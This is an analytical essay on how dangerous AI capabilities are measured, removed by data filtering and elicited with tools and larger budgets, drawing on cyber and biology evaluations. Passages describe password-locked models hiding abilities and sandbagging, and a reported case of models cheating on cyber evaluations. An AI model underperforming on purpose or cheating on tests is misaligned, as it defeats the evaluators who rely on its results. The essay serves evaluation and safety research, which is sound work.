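| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task, an evaluator who counts correct steps sees scores rise from 5 to 8 to 9 to 9.9. An evaluator who marks the task all or nothing sees a model that at first seems unable to do it, then occasionally succeeds, and eventually usually succeeds. If the model has a 0.50 chance of getting each step right, 100 attempts have a 91% chance of producing no successes. The model could improve a great deal before its all-or-nothing score rose noticeably above zero.

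### Replies to the metric argument

The first reply is that people often care about the whole task. Wei argued in 2023 that someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and a near miss is no use. Similarly, if a thief needs all ten steps to get a clinic's records, a model that completes only nine does not get the thief the records. The rise in whole-task success from 11% to 90% is therefore a real change in what the thief can do. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument shows that an evaluator who had measured the individual steps could have anticipated this change.

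It is also unclear which scale shows the true rate of progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 is a gain of nine percentage points, but it is also a tenfold reduction in mistakes. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no available measure of AI capability has intervals with a fixed meaning. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly, for example, is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four. If Lewis is right, there may be no fact about whether a capability itself grew smoothly or suddenly, only facts about how particular scores changed. Epoch AI presents its index as linear, with each ten-point gain in theory equally impressive, but the intervals depend on the assumptions of its statistical model.

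A third reply comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024), which compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a particular point, even with continuous measures. So the choice of metric explains some jumps but probably not all of them.

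Ruan and colleagues approached the dispute by adding data. With only five models spread over a huge range of sizes, even a smooth curve can look like a step, because no model falls on the slope. They used 77 models and four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They fitted curves to the weaker models only and used them to predict how the stronger ones would score. The results followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the predictions were often accurate even when the weaker models had scored only slightly above chance. They also published predictions for models that did not yet exist, and these held up when the models came out.

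The predictions were much more accurate when based on a model's scores on other benchmarks than on the computing power used to train it, probably because some developers can train far more capable models with the same computing power. Legal thresholds based on computing power are therefore a poor way to predict when a particular skill will appear.

Prediction is hardest when no model has yet begun to succeed. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4 in Ho and colleagues' formula, and the best model's capability starts at 2 and rises by 0.55 a year, their estimate of the recent pace. The best score would be 2% at first, then 14%, 60% and 93% in the next three years. In the first year an evaluator would have almost no evidence to predict from. Ho and colleagues note that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near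 the flat bottom of the curve. An evaluator who relied on such estimates would expect a capability to arrive later than it does.

### Rules that depend on a capability "emerging"

A rule that requires safeguards once a capability "emerges" lets whoever designs the test determine when they are required. In the ten-step example, one evaluator might look for a single success in 100 attempts, which a model with a success rate of 0.80 per step would almost certainly achieve. Another might wait until the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts, which takes a per-step rate of about 0.93. Both could say that the capability emerged when the model passed their test, but several versions of the model might be released between those two points.

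A workable rule would name the task, the success rate and the number of attempts. It would also require evaluators to measure success on each step, so that progress is visible while the whole-task score is still near zero. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which it sets below the level that matters, serve a similar purpose if the gap is wide enough. An alert at 10% on the whole task and a limit at 50% correspond to per-step success rates of about 0.79 and 0.93, which are close enough that a single new version could pass both.

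With an 11% success rate, a thief who tries ten clinics has a 68% chance of getting into at least one. The capability is therefore useful to the thief well before a typical evaluator would report it.

The rule also has to specify what help the model gets during the test. If a model with a success rate of 0.80 per step can detect each failure and retry the step once, its rate per step rises to 0.96, and its chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. A developer could add this ability with a few lines of software, without changing the model.

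## Training experiments: whether one capability can be removed alone

Researchers can test whether a capability can be removed alone by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether the training data included material on one hazardous subject. They then give both versions the same tests. If the version trained without that material does worse on the subject and just as well on everything else, the hazardous capability is to that extent separate from the others. This holds however strongly scores on the subject correlate with other scores across released models, because a correlation doesn't show that removing one capability would remove the other.

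A failed removal is harder to interpret. The skill may depend on the same abilities as ordinary work, or the researchers may have missed half the relevant documents. Removal can also appear to succeed when the model still has the skill but has stopped showing it. Researchers can check for this by training the altered model a little further and seeing how quickly the skill returns, in line with Harding and Sharadin's suggestion about fine-tuning.

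### Unlearning

Early attempts used unlearning, in which developers train a finished model further to suppress selected knowledge. Much of this research uses WMDP, the set of questions on hazardous knowledge whose scores Ren and colleagues compared with general capability. Its biology questions are multiple-choice with four options, and they cover facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into cells that aren't dividing. The team that published WMDP in 2024 also released documents for models to forget and an unlearning method that lowered WMDP scores while leaving general ability mostly intact.

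Later tests weakened this evidence of a separate capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests in which researchers reversed the effects of such methods with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the model slightly after a small batch of text. Sometimes this worked even with text unrelated to the hazardous subject. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge, so the low scores were poor evidence that anyone could remove it.

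### Training without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, filtered the documents out before training. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 WMDP biology documents. Their strong filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version sent suspect documents from the final stage of training to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

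The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so they differed mainly in what had been left out of their training data.

WMDP's biology questions have a flaw that lets a test-taker get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

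For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model that disrupt its internal processing of hazardous text.

| Test of hazardous biology | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Worse than the unfiltered model | Slightly worse still |
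| After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text | No recovery | Knowledge soon returns |
| After fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Resists for less than a tenth as long |
| With the answer in a supplied passage | Answers well | Mostly fails |
| With fine-tuning and a supplied passage | Answers well | Answers well |

The fine-tuning results are the best evidence here that a developer can remove hazardous knowledge from a model and leave the rest. But removing it doesn't make the model safe to give to a determined attacker. The longest attack used about 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

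### Supplying the missing facts

The passages in the last two rows came from an "open-book" test. For each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write a question that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so although they lacked the facts, they could still read a passage about hazardous biology and use what it said.

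Whether the hazard is gone therefore depends on the whole system, including the model's tools. A filtered model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could look it up directly, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for easily found facts but less convincing for a paper that a novice could find but not follow. The open-book test can't settle this, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. A company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of a filtered model's ability to look things up by connecting it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

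Another of their experiments shows that a WMDP score can be a poor measure of knowledge. They trained models on falsified biology documents, expecting this to suppress the real facts, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess.

### Smaller effects and larger models

Researchers at Anthropic got a weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025). They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance shrank by a third. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so there was little knowledge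 to remove.

When Chen and colleagues made their filter too strict, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. This suggests that weapons-related knowledge is easy to separate from prose and programming but harder to separate from closely related sciences. They also found that adding a second classifier, which had scored best on artificial test documents, slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge. If they had tried only that filter, they might have concluded that the knowledge could not be separated.

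These models were all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives some reason to expect filtering to work better as models grow. Its experiments removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, and the effect was smaller in smaller models.

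In a later forum post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien nonetheless worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold up as models improve. The two views are compatible because a larger model may lack just as many facts and still reason better from whatever information an attacker gives it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a removal experiment on a far larger model, targeting a skill more than a body of facts. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stages of training that steer a model towards particular tasks. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during these stages. The company traced the rise to security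 material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both from the training of the version intended for open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot tested the effect of the removal using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program's source code, its compiled version and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Maier gives the scores with and without the removal, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the score for Kimi K3.

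| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |

The new model scored 90.5 points with the security material and 81.0 without it, while its predecessor scored 33.3. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, or 17% of the new model's 57.2-point gain over its predecessor.

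The fraction of the gain lost depends on the scale. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and erased about 27% of the gain on the logit scale that Kearns used.

The number of tasks matters more. The three scores match 7, 19 and 17 tasks solved out of 21, and the 85.7% that Constantin reports for a rival model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, matches 18. The test therefore probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that chance could easily produce. The released model's lead of ten tasks over Kimi K3 would be much harder to attribute to chance.

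One test of one model family can show that a model may become very good at writing exploits even after its developer has removed the security material it could find from the later stages of training, but not how much of that skill comes from security material overall. The removal did not cover Kimi K3's original training, so the new model probably kept whatever it had learned there. A test of exploit writing also doesn't cover other parts of a cyber attack, such as moving through a network unnoticed. Concluding that the removal affected only hacking would require both versions' scores on ordinary programming.

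Some evidence suggests that hacking is more separate from programming than one would conclude from the surviving five sixths. Moonshot AI reports that the score on its own test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% for Kimi K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. Over the same period, the exploit score rose from 33.3% to 81.0%, even with the security material removed. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but someone who followed only the coding score would not have expected such a large rise in the exploit score.

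Kimi K3 had also been behind in this field. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the American standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests the cause may be distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. If those outputs contained little about hacking, Kimi K3 would be an accidental example of a model that learned to program without learning to attack, but nobody outside Moonshot can easily check this.

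### Facts and skills

In discussing toxic language, O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why biology might separate more easily. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but fails for propensities, which don't require precise knowledge.

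Their idea plausibly extends to cyber operations, though this is an inference. A model can't work out from general biology which viral vector enters a non-dividing cell, so it has to guess if the few documents that mention this are missing from its training data. To exploit a software flaw, a model reads a program, works out what the program will do with an unexpected input, and tries that input. Programmers do much the same when they track down an ordinary crash. A developer who deleted every text about hacking would therefore still be training the model on those steps, and could stop only by giving up the programming ability that customers pay for.

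However, the two experiments are weak evidence that biology and hacking differ, because the experiments themselves differ in almost every other respect. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for small models from the start of training and mostly tested recall. Moonshot filtered only the later training data of a model with nearly three trillion parameters, and its test supplied the source code and a hint. Moonshot's test was therefore closer to the open-book biology test, on which the filtered models also did well. Both results fit the simpler explanation that, in either field, filtering removes stored facts but leaves the model able to use information it is given.

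Researchers could check this by swapping the tests. They could train one model without documents about published software flaws and ask it to recall those flaws. They could train another without hazardous biology and ask it to diagnose a failed laboratory procedure from the notes. If the simpler explanation is right, the first model will do badly and the second will do fairly well. The second result would matter more for safety. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge, while real biological risk may also depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using tools.

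Until someone runs such tests, these results are a reason to list domain knowledge and capabilities under separate headings, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. If the developer of the bug-finding model removed every document about known flaws in the software that clinics use, the model might no longer recall those flaws. A thief could still paste in a page describing one, or give the model the source code and ask it to find a new one.

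## Elicitation experiments: how prompts, tools and computing budget change what a model can do

A thief who gives the bug-finding model some source code may get a real flaw, a wrong answer or nothing useful. The outcome depends partly on how he words the request, whether the model can run the code and how many tokens he pays for. Researchers measure these effects by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt, tools and computing budget.

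### Capability relative to methods and a budget

Let s(M, e, b) be the share of tasks that model M completes when a tester uses elicitation method e and spends budget b. The method includes the prompt, the tools, the scaffolding and the number of attempts. A benchmark score is one value of this function. The tester can define the model's capability as the best result over a stated set of methods, E, within a stated budget, B:

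C(M; E, B) = the largest s(M, e, b) for any e in E and any b up to B

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model can find the planted flaw in at least 30% of test programs, and its testers get these results:

| Method | $1 per program | $10 per program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6% | 9% |
| Prompt plus a tool that runs code | 14% | 41% |

A tester who allows only the plain prompt reports a capability of 9% and clears the model. A second tester, who allows the tool but only $1 per program, reports 14% and also clears it. A third allows the tool and $10 per program and reports 41%, so the developer has to add safeguards. These testers could accept all four measurements and still disagree, because they chose different values of E and B. Adding methods or money can raise C but never lower it. The definition requires testers to write down how wide they set the background conditions,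 though it doesn't solve the philosophers' problem of how wide those conditions should be.

Reporting the best of many results also risks overstating a capability. If a tester tries forty prompts on the same programs, part of the best prompt's lead will be due to luck. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses a procedure that reduces this risk. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff choose the scaffolding on a small development set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set.

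METR (2026) also reviewed ways of reporting how scores vary with spending. If extra spending barely changes the score, a single score is enough. If the score keeps rising, a tester could report how much spending it takes to reach a given score. That figure is often the most useful for hazard analysis, because testers can compare a result such as "finds a flaw half the time for $40" directly with an attacker's budget.

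### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ:

- in ten attempts, 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%
- in a hundred attempts, 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

If each attempt costs $10, a success costs $10 ÷ 0.02 = $500 on average. A tester who allows one attempt could report that the model almost never solves the task, while another who allows many reports that it usually does. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for cybersecurity, similarly argues that a best-of-several score shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as a single-attempt score.

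The calculation depends on two assumptions, the first being that attempts are independent. METR looked at tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to the limit of what OpenAI's GPT-5 could do. An agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mostly have helped with the mixed third. An average score doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. A model that scores 2% on a hundred tasks might have a 2% chance on each, in which case a hundred attempts per task would solve about 87 of them. But if it always solves the same two tasks and never the others, a hundred attempts would still solve only two.

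The second assumption is that someone can recognise a success. A thief knows when he has got into a network, but a novice with a hundred versions of a laboratory procedure, two of which work, has to test them or pick one. A random pick has a 2% chance of being right. METR cites experiments from 2024 in which models kept solving more problems as researchers increased the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. Where no automatic checker existed, common ways of picking one answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples. Best-of-a-hundred scores are a better guide to hazards in software, where a computer can often check the result at once, than in laboratory biology, where a check may take days and use up materials.

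### Early evidence of unused ability

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, including better prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. It expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement without the technique.

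Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a fairly small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It then outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power. The fine-tuning was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power, and it used only about 0.1% as much computing power as the model's original training. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques of this kind and estimated that most were worth more than a fivefold increase. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also limited to particular tasks, as a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation.

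These comparisons show that methods that use few resources can raise scores, but not how often testers miss an ability that a model already has. Researchers rarely know the full extent of a model's abilities, so they can't tell what a test has missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this by hiding known abilities. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password.

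On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on problems from one field usually restored performance in other locked fields, even when each field had its own password.

The method was less reliable without good demonstrations. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, many of them wrong, often left the locked model's performance well below its hidden level, however many answers the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the performance in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model got so few answers right that there was little to reward. A tester looking for a skill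 beyond that of any available expert might lack both good demonstrations and enough correct answers to reward.

Recovery is probably harder in practice than these experiments suggest. In a small additional experiment, models trained from the start to hide the skill took two to four times as much data to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

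### A hacking benchmark from 29% to 95%

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system. Earlier studies had reported success rates of 29%, 40% and 72%. Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% with well-known techniques, such as letting the model reason before each action, adding a planning step, installing more software and allowing several attempts.

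The jump from 29% to 95% exaggerates the effect of elicitation, because the studies used different models. The 29% came from Google's Gemini 1.0, the 40% from GPT-4, and the 95% from GPT-4o, with a newer reasoning model, o1-preview, doing the planning. The studies also left out different tasks. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 that nobody could solve as set, for instance because a website had disappeared. Solving 40 tasks gives a score of 40% on the original 100 but 47% on the remaining 85.

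Their other results allow a fairer comparison, with GPT-4o doing all the work:

| Set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 1 | 26 |
| Basic agent | 10 | 43 |
| Improved agent | 5 | 79 |

The same model therefore solved three times as many tasks after a few weeks of fairly simple engineering. No single change explains the gain. Turtayev and colleagues undid one improvement at a time from their best set-up, which solved 81 tasks, and the score fell by two to eight tasks each time.

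The agent may have solved some of the exercises from memory. It occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, which suggests that some of the exercises were in the models' training data. When it had to submit flags without working through the exercises, it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy enough to solve at a glance. Memorization affects the comparison within GPT-4o less, since the model had the same training data in all three rows, but extra attempts give a model more chances to recall a memorized answer.

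### Larger inference budgets

Until late 2025, giving an agent a larger token budget often made little difference, because the agent would lose track of its work or repeat its mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this had changed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The longer runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

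AISI found a similar pattern in longer simulated attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The choice of model mattered more. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8.

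*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern seen in hacking also holds in other fields. Six models were given the same simple scaffolding on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs and could submit many answers per run. In half of the runs, it was told whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain compared with the budgets that published evaluations typically use.

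| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
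| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems. The small gains in software may understate the effect of extra computing, because they start from already large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the same research programme, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when budgets rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the clearest example of a test where a longer run hardly helps. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

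How a tester divides the budget also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget raised the score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse, probably because each short attempt ended before the model had made enough progress. Two testers who both report a budget of 10 million tokens may therefore have used quite different methods.

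Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates what a user would get, because the researchers gave the model credit if any of its answers was correct, while a user without the answer key would have to pick one.

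### One model, two time horizons

Budgets also affect a popular summary measure, the time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. On AISI's short cyber exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a rule required safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least eight hours, these models would need them if tested with the larger budget but not with the smaller one.

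AISI attributes the difference to task length. In its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a tester who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

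AISI nevertheless kept the lower limit for some of its published trends. It explained in May 2026 that without the limit, models would succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon, and that the limit keeps results comparable between models. The Frontier Model Forum says a valid assessment needs both proper elicitation and consistent testing protocols, but these aims can conflict. A low, uniform budget may be suitable for ranking models but not for deciding whether one of them is dangerous.

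Some evaluators give models much larger computing budgets than others do. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model must rebuild an existing program from scratch. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and it warns that the scores aren't comparable with those in its paper, which used different tasks and limits. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, while other software benchmarks often stop at $1 to $10 per task. Some of the original programs were probably in the models' training data, so memorization may account for part of their success.

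### Where more budget does not help

In a joint international exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens had minimal impact. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised success on an offensive security benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one, where agents often missed the key piece of evidence and then spent the extra money on more searches.

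A token limit alone can also prevent a model from completing a task. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that often used up its tokens before writing anything. On two of its tasks, doubling the limit raised the success rate from one run in eight to four in four, even though the instructions still stated the old limit. In both this experiment and the hacking exercise, the record showed an agent running out of tokens, but only a run with a higher limit could show whether the limit caused the failure.

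Using more computing power at the time of use can also only partly substitute for training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that returns diminish and that models trained with more computing power score higher at any inference budget. A developer that trained with a tenth of the computing power would need roughly 25 times as much at the time of use to compensate. MIRI also found that performance eventually levelled off, which AISI did not see on its simulated attacks. For tasks that long, performance may level off only beyond 100 million tokens.

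### What a failed attempt shows

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, ten independent attempts will all fail 82% of the time, and a hundred will all fail 13% of the time. A run of failures therefore puts an upper limit on the success rate. After a hundred failures, for example, a rate above about 3% would be surprising. This limit applies only to the method and budget the tester used, so the tester still knows little about how the model would perform with a different tool or a budget ten times larger.

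A model can also fail a test for reasons other than a lack of skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found refusals and faulty tool use among the problems in 6,390 records of test runs. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester has to check how a model reached the right answer before crediting it with the skill.

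Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of what a set of failed tests is worth. They place every AI system on a single scale of danger and assume that tests can miss a dangerous ability but never report one that isn't there. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound, as OpenAI says of its own test results. The quality of testing at each level is a detection rate, k. If k is constant, the chance of failing to notice that a system is d units past a threshold is

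P(miss) = e^(−kd)

The first illustration compares two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce its results.

| | k = 2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate | 0.5 units | 2 units |
| Chance of missing a system 1 unit past the threshold | 14% | 61% |
| Chance of missing a system 5 units past the threshold | Less than 0.01% | 8% |

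Suppose an evaluator thinks before testing that a system is equally likely to be one unit past the threshold or safely below it. If the tests find nothing, the probability that it is past the threshold falls from 50% to 12% with the better programme, but only to 38% with the weaker one. A report of "no dangerous capability found" can therefore be fairly reassuring or hardly reassuring, depending on how thoroughly the evaluators tested.

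Tests also need to cover levels above the threshold. In a second illustration, Bova and colleagues lowered the detection rate to 0.1 for levels one unit or more past the threshold, as might happen if nobody had built harder tests. The chance that the crossing would still be undetected when systems reached the top of the scale rose to about 10% for the better programme and 40% for the weaker one.

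The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured k for a real set of tests. A single scale of danger is also a strong assumption, because an AI model can improve at hacking much faster than at programming in general. The mathematical model is still useful for thinking about elicitation effort, since better prompts, better tools and larger computing budgets all raise k.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

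Turtayev and colleagues say their results show abilities that had been "readily accessible" all along. On this view, GPT-4o could already solve the 79 tasks, and earlier testers had failed to notice. The opposing view is that the improved agent is a new system, with a planner, extra software and a memory of its own actions, and that we can learn little about the original model from its score. Harding and Sharadin take a similar position on further training and complex scaffolding.

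Greenblatt and colleagues say a model "exhibits" a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs. It "possesses" the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. In their experiments, they had hidden the skill themselves, but they recognise that in other cases it is often unclear whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one.

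The amount of help a method provides is some evidence of whether it reveals an existing ability or creates a new one, as Harding and Sharadin suggest for fine-tuning. One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program, so if performance returns after a single example, the ability was almost certainly there already. At the other extreme, one technique that Davidson and colleagues surveyed involved further training on carefully cleaned scientific text, with about a tenth of the computing power used in the original training, which is enough to teach a model a good deal. Most methods fall between these cases, and no percentage of the original computing power separates revealing an ability from creating one.

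Researchers can also remove or replace parts of a system to see how much each contributes. When Turtayev and colleagues left out the extra software packages, the agent solved 78 tasks instead of 81, so the packages contributed little to the score. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything except planning reduced the score to 71, which was still far above the 43 tasks that GPT-4o solved in ten attempts with the basic set-up. The score therefore depended on both the model and the scaffolding.

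The hazard is the same whether an outsider's scaffolding reveals an ability the model already had or creates a new one, so the dispute is mainly about responsibility. The developer should have found an existing ability before release, but if the scaffolding created the ability, the outsider has built a new product and arguably should have tested it.

### Matching the budget to the attacker

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets and choosing test conditions to suit the actor of concern. Tests with large budgets show what a well-funded group could do, and tests with small ones show what almost anyone could do. At AISI's average of $10 for a 50-million-token run, the thief targeting a clinic could buy about 50 attempts for $500. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would be assuming that the thief would spend only about 50 cents.

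Matching an attacker's budget is hard because an attacker needs only one success against one target, while an evaluator needs to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable estimate. A hundred tasks with five runs each would cost about $5,000 at $10 a run, but $1.3 million at the price of the longest MirrorCode run. Prices also fall, and AISI points out that capabilities that are prohibitively expensive at first may become affordable later. An evaluation based on today's budgets can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

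### Safety margins and retesting

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous, to allow for later improvements in tools and prompts. Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget kept adding the same amount, about 5 percentage points, this model would reach roughly 35% at 100 million tokens.

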